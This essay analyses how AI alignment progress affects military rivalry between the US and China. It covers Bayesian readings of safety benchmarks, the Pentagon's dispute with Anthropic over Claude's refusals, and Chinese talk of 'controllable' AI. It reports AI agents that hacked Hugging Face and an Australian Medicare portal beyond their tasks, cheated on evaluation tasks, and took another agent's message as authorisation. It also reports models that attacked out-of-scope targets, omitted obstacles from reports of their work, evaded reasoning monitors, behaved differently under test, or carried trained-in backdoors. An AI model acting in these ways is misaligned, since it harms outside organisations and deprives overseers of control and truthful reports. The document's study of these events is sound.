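Suppose a company in country A announces that its AI now scores much higher on following instructions. Country B wants to know whether A's programme is cautious enough to hold back a system likely to cause accidents, and whether A's army is ready to rely on AI. B initially estimates a 50% chance that the programme is cautious and a 20% chance that the army is ready, and treats the two as independent. It also guesses how likely the announcement would be in each case. All these figures are invented.

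| A's programme | B's estimate before | Chance of the announcement | B's estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and ready | 10% | 90% | 22.5% |
| Cautious but not ready | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Ready but not cautious | 10% | 70% | 17.5% |
| Neither | 40% | 10% | 10% |

B uses Bayes' rule to calculate the last column. It multiplies each earlier estimate by the chance of the announcement in that row, then divides by the sum of these products, 0.40. The first entry is 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.40 = 0.225.

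B now puts the chance that the programme is cautious at 72.5%, up from 50%, and the chance that the army is ready at 40%, up from 20%. The same news gives B reason to be both reassured and alarmed. The chance of the combination B should fear most, a ready army and an incautious programme, rises from 10% to 17.5%.

The result depends on a ready programme being more likely than an unready one to make the announcement. That is plausible for instruction-following, because a stronger model and training for military use would both raise the score. Suppose the company instead announces that its model is better at refusing dangerous requests from the public. If a cautious programme has a 60% chance of announcing this and an incautious one has a 20% chance, whether or not the army is ready, B's estimate of caution rises to 75% and its estimate of readiness stays at 20%. The chance that the programme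 is both ready and incautious, the most frightening combination, falls to 5%.

In this example, caution is not the same as peaceful intent, and B learns nothing from the announcement about how likely A is to order an attack.

B could narrow the possibilities by comparing the safety score of A's model with the scores of equally capable models. If the score is ordinary for a model of that strength, it probably shows only that the model is strong. An unusually high score suggests that someone worked specifically on the property the benchmark measures, but if that property is instruction-following, the work could have been done by a safety researcher or a military contractor.

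### Whether governments pay attention to the scores

A sceptic could object that states judge each other's armies by deployments, weapons purchases and computing power, and ignore safety benchmarks. Some of the figures support this, since scores on MT-Bench, TruthfulQA and QuALITY follow computing power so closely that a government that already counts its rival's chips would learn little more from them. Likewise, in the Bayesian example, if B had seen contracts and field trials and was already 90% sure that A's army was ready, the announcement would raise that figure only to 96%.

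The objection is weaker before a state deploys a system. Training like InstructGPT's needs no new data centre, so a benchmark score might be the first public sign that it has taken place.

When governments examine rivals' models, they tend to run their own tests and focus on capability. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it weaker than its developer claimed, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American model managed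 six or seven. This comes close to measuring usable capability directly. The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive hacking, but their main results concerned what the model could do.

Other American assessments treat the behaviour of Chinese models as a danger to their users. The contractor Booz Allen Hamilton found that three of four Chinese models wrote less secure code when the user seemed to work for the American government, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026). Booz Allen did not show that anyone had planted the flaws. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, and it worries most that American firms will come to depend on them.

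The closest example of a military reading of benchmark scores comes from a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, and it uses capability scores, not safety scores. Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), a Chinese translation of the think tank's report, cites Chinese models' results on a programming benchmark and says the models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning. Chinese military researchers were also responding to capability when they took an interest in AlphaGo.

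None of these examples shows a government treating a rival's better safety scores as a sign of military readiness, so the argument that one would do so rests on reasoning. However, intelligence agencies seldom publish such judgements, and most of the examples are American. China's assessments would be more revealing, because Chinese analysts probably have to rely more on what developers publish. The Americans could test Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro closely because their developers released the weights. Chinese companies can query leading American models from outside, and American agencies accuse them of doing so on a large scale to copy the models' abilities, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). But the companies cannot switch off those models' safeguards to see how they would respond to an American commander.

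## OpenAI's agents in 2026: what happens when a capable system exceeds its orders

If better alignment makes an AI system more usable, poor alignment should make it less usable. In 2026 several of OpenAI's systems did things nobody had told them to do, and the company paused training and held back a new model. These events test the claim, although a company, not an army, made the decisions. They also show what a disobedient system can do to people who have no say in how its owner runs it.

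### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, on machines that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got online anyway. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

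Nobody ordered the intrusion. Each running copy of a model, or agent, had a task to solve, and many agents looked for the answer elsewhere. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but some kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they expected the scoring program to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

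OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate at its offices for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), writes that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used a channel that OpenAI had not approved. But OpenAI asked the researchers to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders depend mostly on OpenAI for the earlier history, and the company admits that one of its teams saw some of the behaviour in late May.

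A commander would worry about whose instructions the agents followed. One agent paused after noting that its task did not cover Hugging Face. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to join in, and some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. An army could not plan around agents that behaved so differently, and an enemy might redirect them by faking a message from another agent.

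OpenAI had run the tests without many of the protections it uses in its products. When it later ran models with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI measured this itself, using a test it designed after the incident. If the result is roughly right, a foreign government that hears of such an incident learns how a model behaved in one set-up, and the owner may be able to make the same model much more obedient without retraining it.

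### The Australian portal

A month before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

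The damage was small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). But the incident may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

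Australia did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August but told the Australian agency only on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for public tip-offs. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days later. The government then set up a taskforce, and the affair strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

Australia is an American ally and the agent took little of value, so the Australian government had good reason to accept that nobody had ordered the intrusion. China's government would have found this harder to believe if an American agent had entered a Chinese ministry's network and the company had taken three months to mention it.

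Better alignment would make such accidents rarer but each remaining intrusion more alarming. Suppose that for every intrusion a rival orders, its AI systems commit ten by accident. Any given intrusion then has a 1 in 11 chance of being deliberate. If better training prevents nine of the ten accidents and the rival orders as many intrusions as before, the chance rises to 1 in 2. When poor alignment makes accidents common, a government that ordered an intrusion can plausibly claim it was an accident.

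### The model that OpenAI held back

After the July intrusion, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also tightened its rules for the most severe alerts, so that staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

On 20 September an agent in training got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the company took about two and a half hours more to stop the run. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any work in which they used software tools.

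A different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is the best evidence that disobedience can keep a strong system out of use. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it at the end of September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that in internal tests it was better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, and it was less reliable in describing what it had done.

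OpenAI had also been trying to fix "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a job is finished, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on this. Users want an agent that pushes through a software error but stops at a locked door, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between the two that made it hard to train for both (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

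OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, only seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher on a test of multi-step professional work than GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, at less than a third of the cost.

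GPT-6.2 Astra was not clearly more obedient than GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it did about as well on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI apparently only had to restore obedience to about its earlier level and add stronger safeguards before it could sell the extra capability.

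So the episode supports the claim that fixing obedience releases capability, and a rival could not have counted on the delay lasting.

### A British test and OpenAI's own

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how often OpenAI's models would attack targets that nobody had asked them to attack. These were software supply chain attacks, which tamper with code that other people's programs rely on. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the figures.

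| Model | Runs with a completed attack on an out-of-scope target |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its release, so the attacks touched no live systems. AISI also switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block such activity. GPT-6 Astra often requested permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

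AISI warns that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. Some of the rise from 0% to 29.2% may come from GPT-6 Astra being better at hacking, because the table counts completed attacks, which take skill as well as disobedience.

OpenAI's own results are more favourable to GPT-6 Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also says the newer model is less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions. These results and the less favourable ones may both be accurate, since a model can respect a clearly marked target and still overstep when the boundary is vague or an unexpected route opens up. An army would need to know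 how the system behaves in those less clear situations, because they are common in war.

### Reaching a target and respecting limits

An agent that doesn't reliably respect limits can still be very reliable at reaching its target. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the network's research section in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The typical run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

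The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test still shows that GPT-6 Astra, which attacked out-of-scope targets in almost three runs in ten, could be highly effective when someone gave it a target.

The claim that unreliable AI is less usable is therefore too broad. The July agents failed as test subjects because they would not stop, but an army might value that persistence in an agent it had sent against an enemy. This kind of disobedience harms its owner most when an operation has to stay limited, such as a warning strike on a single radar station.

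### Whether an army would set the same bar

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence of what a defence ministry would do with a similar model. Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. The company had set a lower bar for its own research, where the agent that entered the Medicare portal ran without the usual safeguards. A ministry using its own system on its own computers is more like OpenAI's researchers than its customers.

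Even a model OpenAI considers fit to release can fail some safety tests. Soon after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, Sol failed 4.3% of a safety stress test for using computers and tried to get round warnings 23.5% of the time, compared with 17.4% and 64.4% for its predecessor.

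A company also has to be strict because it runs a model so often. If customers give a model ten million tasks a day and it seriously oversteps in one task in 100,000, the company has about 100 incidents a day. An army that used the same model for 50 missions would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of any incident.

The rate of overstepping an army would accept depends on how the loss from an overstep compares with the gain from a success. The figures here assume, for simplicity, that a mission that oversteps gains nothing. At the 29.2% rate in AISI's test, using the system is worthwhile only if the loss from an overstep is less than about 2.4 times the gain from a success (0.708 ÷ 0.292). At GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3%, the loss can be up to about 15 times the gain. These rates come from one simulation and would differ in the field, but they show how much room a state at war might have to use a system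 that sometimes oversteps. If most of the stray damage falls on the enemy, the state's leaders may hardly count it as a loss.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* requires safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. A defence ministry could drop the safeguards against malicious users, but it would need the ones against the model's unauthorised actions.

Some risks would still restrain a state at war. The July agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network, and an army would not want its agents loose in its own command systems. A stray attack could bring a neutral country or a nuclear power into the war. Stopping an agent could also take too long, since in September even a company that was watching for trouble needed hours to shut down one training run.

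A state at war would probably accept failure rates that OpenAI would not, at least for attacks on an enemy it was already fighting hard, but it would be less willing to accept them for limited strikes in a crisis. No army has published a decision that would test this. The nearest precedent is that the United States was willing to leave some nuclear weapons abroad without locks for years. If a rival assumes the other side's AI is too likely to exceed its orders to be used, that assumption would protect it least in an all-out war.

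### Why disobedience abroad is no comfort

Foreign governments could not safely hope that American agents would stay disobedient, because their disobedience had already affected outsiders such as Hugging Face and the Australian government, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Anthropic's tests led to similar accidents. In July the company disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

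These accidents were frequent but mild, which affects whether a rival should fear better alignment. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so even a tiny failure rate per run can produce incidents every year. Suppose a rival is certain to suffer one intrusion a year on the scale of the Medicare case, doing a hundredth of the harm of a successful ordered attack. Better training removes the accidents but, as in the earlier example, raises the chance that an ordered attack succeeds from 60% to 99%. The rival then expects to be worse off if it puts the yearly chance of an ordered attack above about 2.6% (0.01 ÷ 0.39).

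Larger accidents would raise that threshold. The Zero Energy results suggest that they could happen, because a model able to take over a well-defended network when ordered to might also do it without orders.

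## The United States: alignment as a military advantage, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from its customers because the model overstepped its limits. Some Americans argue that disobedience will also stop armies from using AI, and present alignment research as a way for the United States to gain a military advantage over China. In 2026 the Pentagon had a different problem. It considered Anthropic's model Claude highly capable, but Anthropic would not permit two uses of it. The Pentagon banned Claude, and the court records of the dispute show in unusual detail how a military regards a model that may refuse a task.

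### The argument that alignment wins wars

The Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) makes the simplest case that alignment is a military advantage. It compares a misaligned AI to a missile that explodes on the launch pad and is as likely to hurt its builders as their enemies. Leopold Aschenbrenner had imagined billions of automated scientists inventing new weapons. The essay replies that such scientists would make serious errors and might only pretend to accept their trainers' guidance. An AI ordered to break into enemy servers might break into its owner's instead. The essay therefore calls AI safety "a required element of geopolitical power" and on that basis supports compulsory outside evaluations of the most advanced systems.

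The missile comparison is too strong, since the British tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that a model can overstep its orders and still be very good at reaching its target. The essay also claims that it wouldn't matter if China built a misaligned transformative AI first, because the AI would weaken China. But one of the essay's examples is an AI that releases plagues in its owner's country, and a plague that began in China would spread to other countries.

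Judd Rosenblatt, the head of AE Studio, brought a similar argument to a much larger audience in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025. He wrote that the country that learns to keep AI aligned will have AI that fights for its interests. He cited RLHF as proof that alignment research makes AI more useful, and called for more funding. AE Studio does alignment research, so it could benefit from that funding.

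The Trump administration accepted part of this reasoning. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended investing in breakthroughs in AI interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its answers), control and robustness. One reason it gave was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake.

*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes the fullest version of the argument. It argues that, until recently, the main obstacle to using AI in national security was that models were not clever enough to plan operations or analyse complex intelligence. As they improve, the main obstacle will be trust. An intelligence assistant is more valuable if it can read more secret files, a planning system if it is linked to command systems, and a hacking agent if it has direct internet access. A careful organisation will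 not give such access to a system it doesn't trust, so better alignment would let the armed forces use more of the capability they already have. CNAS expects the "decisive edge" to go to whoever can deploy systems they can rely on. This is premise 1 of the security argument, put forward by people who want the United States to act on it.

### The evidence in *Off Target*

Armed forces have long dealt with unreliable software. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. In 2003 Patriot systems shot down a British and an American aircraft. Engineers can look for such faults by checking the rules that programmers wrote, but they can't check a neural network this way because its behaviour comes from up to trillions of numbers learned in training.

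CNAS argues that misalignment is worse than ordinary unreliability because a misaligned system can produce worse results as it becomes more capable. In one experiment, an agent learned to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand end. A more agile agent would have made the same mistake faster. A military system trained to win battles might likewise learn nothing about avoiding escalation, and its exercises might never reveal this.

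Tests can also give a false picture of how a model will behave in the field. In some alignment evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting it was being tested more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more. In another study, Anthropic's researchers trained models to behave badly when a trigger appeared. These models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour.

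Most of this evidence comes from experiments on older models. CNAS acknowledges that misbehaviour has been more severe in experiments than in ordinary use, and that some later models from OpenAI and Anthropic were more capable and better behaved. The incidents of summer 2026, which came after the paper, are stronger evidence for its forecast because OpenAI's agents broke into real organisations' systems.

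The paper also explains why a model made for the public may not suit an army. Companies train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but armed forces need them to keep secrets from people without clearance, deceive an enemy and help to use force, and to do so only when someone with authority orders it. CNAS considers this much harder than ordinary alignment. A rival has most to fear from this kind of alignment because it replaces a general reluctance to do harm with obedience to an authorized officer.

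CNAS recommends that the government hire alignment specialists, build test environments that resemble real military systems, and run exercises in which people act as a misaligned model would. It also wants federal agencies to pay for alignment research that companies neglect. It suggests that agencies in sensitive fields consider buying models from at least two developers, so that one company's model can check another's.

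### What the Pentagon demanded and Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute in August 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

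Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its ordinary customers. By January 2026 these terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They also allowed weapons development, according to the conservative site RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

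In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and agree to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained in emails that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

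On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's name for the defence secretary). Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted that the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential.

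Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

The Pentagon did not behave as if Claude were useless or dangerous. On 4 March, a day after the designation, its technology chief, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" in their contract talks. American forces used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

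### Two rulings and an unfinished appeal

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and won in one. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. She also held that the law used for the first designation covers adversaries who might sabotage a system, and that Anthropic was not such an adversary. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

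On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion. The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

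On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December, so the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its supply chain under the second law.

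Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for war activities. He said the company's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two in Lin's account, and they contradict RedState's account of the appeal, in which Anthropic permitted weapons development.

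### Whether a refusal counts as missing capability

The limits on Claude Gov worked in different ways, and only one of them could make the model itself refuse a task.

| Limit | Effect on Claude Gov | What the Pentagon could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Training that teaches the model to refuse some tasks | Could stop work that government users requested | Ask Anthropic for a change, or use another model |
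| Monitoring software | Recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see; could not block anything | Nothing needed |
| Contract terms | Forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Break the contract, since Anthropic could neither see nor stop the use |

Training can directly reduce a model's usable capability. *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from PJ Media, another conservative site, reports that Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. The courts disagreed about how much such refusals mattered. Lin examined a case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.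 The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the fact that restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing requested tasks.

The contract terms caused the dispute, although they did not change the model's abilities. Hegseth's praise suggests that he thought Claude was capable, but his department complained that it could not depend on having that capability when it needed it.

This complaint was strengthened by a military operation in January 2026, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation when talking to a Pentagon software supplier. Lin noted that Michael named no action by Anthropic to stop the use, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company did not object. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless accepted that the episode left the department "uncertain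 whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

Unpredictable refusals are much worse for an army than predictable ones. Suppose a model refuses 5% of its tasks. If planners know which ones, they can assign them to people or to another model and lose little. If they don't know, a plan that gives the model ten tasks has only about a 60% chance of avoiding a refusal (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), if refusals are independent. Similarly, at the hearing in May, Katsas set aside the government's harsher claims about the company and said the Pentagon still had a concern because "the model is unpredictable", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports.

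This worry applies to every advanced model, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box". But the department distrusted Anthropic in particular. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". A supplier that has refused two uses may later refuse a third, perhaps after an army has built its plans around the model.

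A government that saw refusals only as missing capability could have bought a different model, as Anthropic's lawyer argued in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), but the Pentagon went much further. Lin concluded that it wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, while the appeals court concluded that it acted because the company had refused an essential contract term. If Lin is right, the ban is better evidence of the administration's anger than of how armies value obedience.

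But in January, before the quarrel became so bitter, Hegseth had already ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". The Pentagon wanted sole authority, within the law, over how it used AI, and it treated a supplier's right to make exceptions as a defect. So the Pentagon can count a refusal as a missing capability even when the model is able to do the task.

The dispute fits *Off Target* less well on another point. CNAS expects doubts about alignment to hold back military use, but the Pentagon insisted on permission to use Claude in autonomous weapons even though Anthropic thought it too unreliable for them. The Pentagon may not have planned to use Claude in such weapons soon, but its January 2026 AI strategy had already accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

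### How this looks from Beijing

Anthropic's two limits would have given China little protection. The rule on mass surveillance protected Americans, and the terms allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support attacks on computer networks. Only the rule on lethal autonomous warfare limited how the United States might fight another country, and Amodei defended it largely because Claude was not yet reliable enough. By that reasoning, better alignment would remove much of his objection. Anthropic also said that giving up its limits would betray its founding purpose, so it might keep the rule even then. But a Chinese planner could not rely on this, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban.

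The American case for alignment would worry the same planner. When CNAS writes about systems that commanders can rely on, an American official may think of fewer accidents and better decisions, but in Beijing the phrase means that American attacks are more likely to go as planned. The January strategy adds to the worry because it suggests that the Pentagon will deploy AI widely without waiting for perfect alignment. In the example of the benchmark announcement, country B most feared this kind of military, one that is ready to use AI but not especially cautious about it.

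This is an inference from what the Americans wrote, not evidence of what Chinese officials concluded. Those officials could easily have followed the dispute, since the state-run press covered it in articles such as China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026). They may have taken some comfort from seeing the Pentagon give up a model its own secretary admired. The ban left American forces with fewer suppliers, contrary to CNAS's advice.

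The September ruling also makes it harder for an American company to reassure a rival. Suppose a company followed Patell and Guest's idea, wrote sovereignty into its model specification, and trained its model to refuse any order to black out a foreign capital. On the D.C. Circuit's reading, that training would count as manipulating the product, and the Pentagon could exclude the model if it also found that the refusals endangered national security. The reassurance would therefore have to come from the American government, and Beijing would have to trust later administrations to honor it.

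CNAS recommends that the government promote cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing trade secrets. It hopes the United States could use them to give other countries credible assurances. Such a proof could show Beijing that a model's training had included a rule against certain attacks. But if the developer had trained the model only to obey American commanders, the proof would confirm Beijing's fears.

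### Whether an "aligned" system is one an army can depend on

The American argument depends on alignment research producing systems an army can trust. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the field's safety claims are much weaker than they sound. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry.

Safety engineers ask whether a system will harm people or its surroundings and compare the risk with a threshold that society has accepted. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers and AI safety organisations have replaced this idea with a looser one, in which "safety" often means alignment or even capability. They call the change "safety revisionism". Terms such as "safety case", which in engineering means a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, have also lost much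 of their meaning.

Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found the formal study of such risks during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He recommended that nuclear power expose a person to at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. He thought that in a democracy, experts should measure risks, and the public and its representatives should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody has agreed on comparable thresholds for AI, and that developers have used talk of a race with China to set their own. They also reject the idea that AI need only do as well as an average person, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways.

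A short calculation shows how little an ordinary test may prove. If a system has a probability *p* of failing in each trial, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To be 95% confident that *p* is below a chosen limit, an engineer needs enough trials without a failure that the chance of such a run would be only 5% if *p* were at the limit. That takes about 300 trials for a limit of 1 in 100, and about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. The trials also have to resemble real operations, and the system has to behave as it would outside a test, which models that can recognise a test may not do.

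Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that lower standards may weaken the United States against China, because its forces would depend on systems that make deadly mistakes and that enemies can exploit. If so, announcements of "aligned" military AI exaggerate how much usable force it adds, and a rival that believes them will be more afraid than it needs to be. But the rival would still be in danger if American commanders also believed the announcements, because they might deploy an unsafe system.

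Their doubt that AI had shown clear success in military uses is harder to defend after the Zero Energy results. Their point about assurance has held up better, since GPT-6 Astra was skilled at hacking but still went beyond its orders.

Stricter engineering would not end a rival's fear either. An attack system that had passed 30,000 realistic trials would cause fewer accidents than one whose maker merely called it aligned, but it would also give Beijing much better reason to believe that an American attack would succeed.

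## China: "controllable" AI as a condition for military use

Chinese leaders and military writers often say that AI must be "controllable". Officers who doubt they can control it propose limits on its use, so better alignment would probably let the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, give AI more tasks. But the PLA is already buying AI widely, and some of its reasons for keeping people in charge would remain even if AI always obeyed.

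### Three meanings of one word

At a study session on AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should push AI in a "beneficial, safe, and fair direction", according to the state news agency Xinhua (2025). China Policy's *Politburo studies AI developments* reports that he also wanted technical monitoring, risk assessment and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

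In the same session, Xi called for a "self-controlled" base of AI software and hardware. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* reads this as a call for independence from foreign suppliers. The Chinese phrase contains *kekong*, which translators elsewhere render as "controllable".

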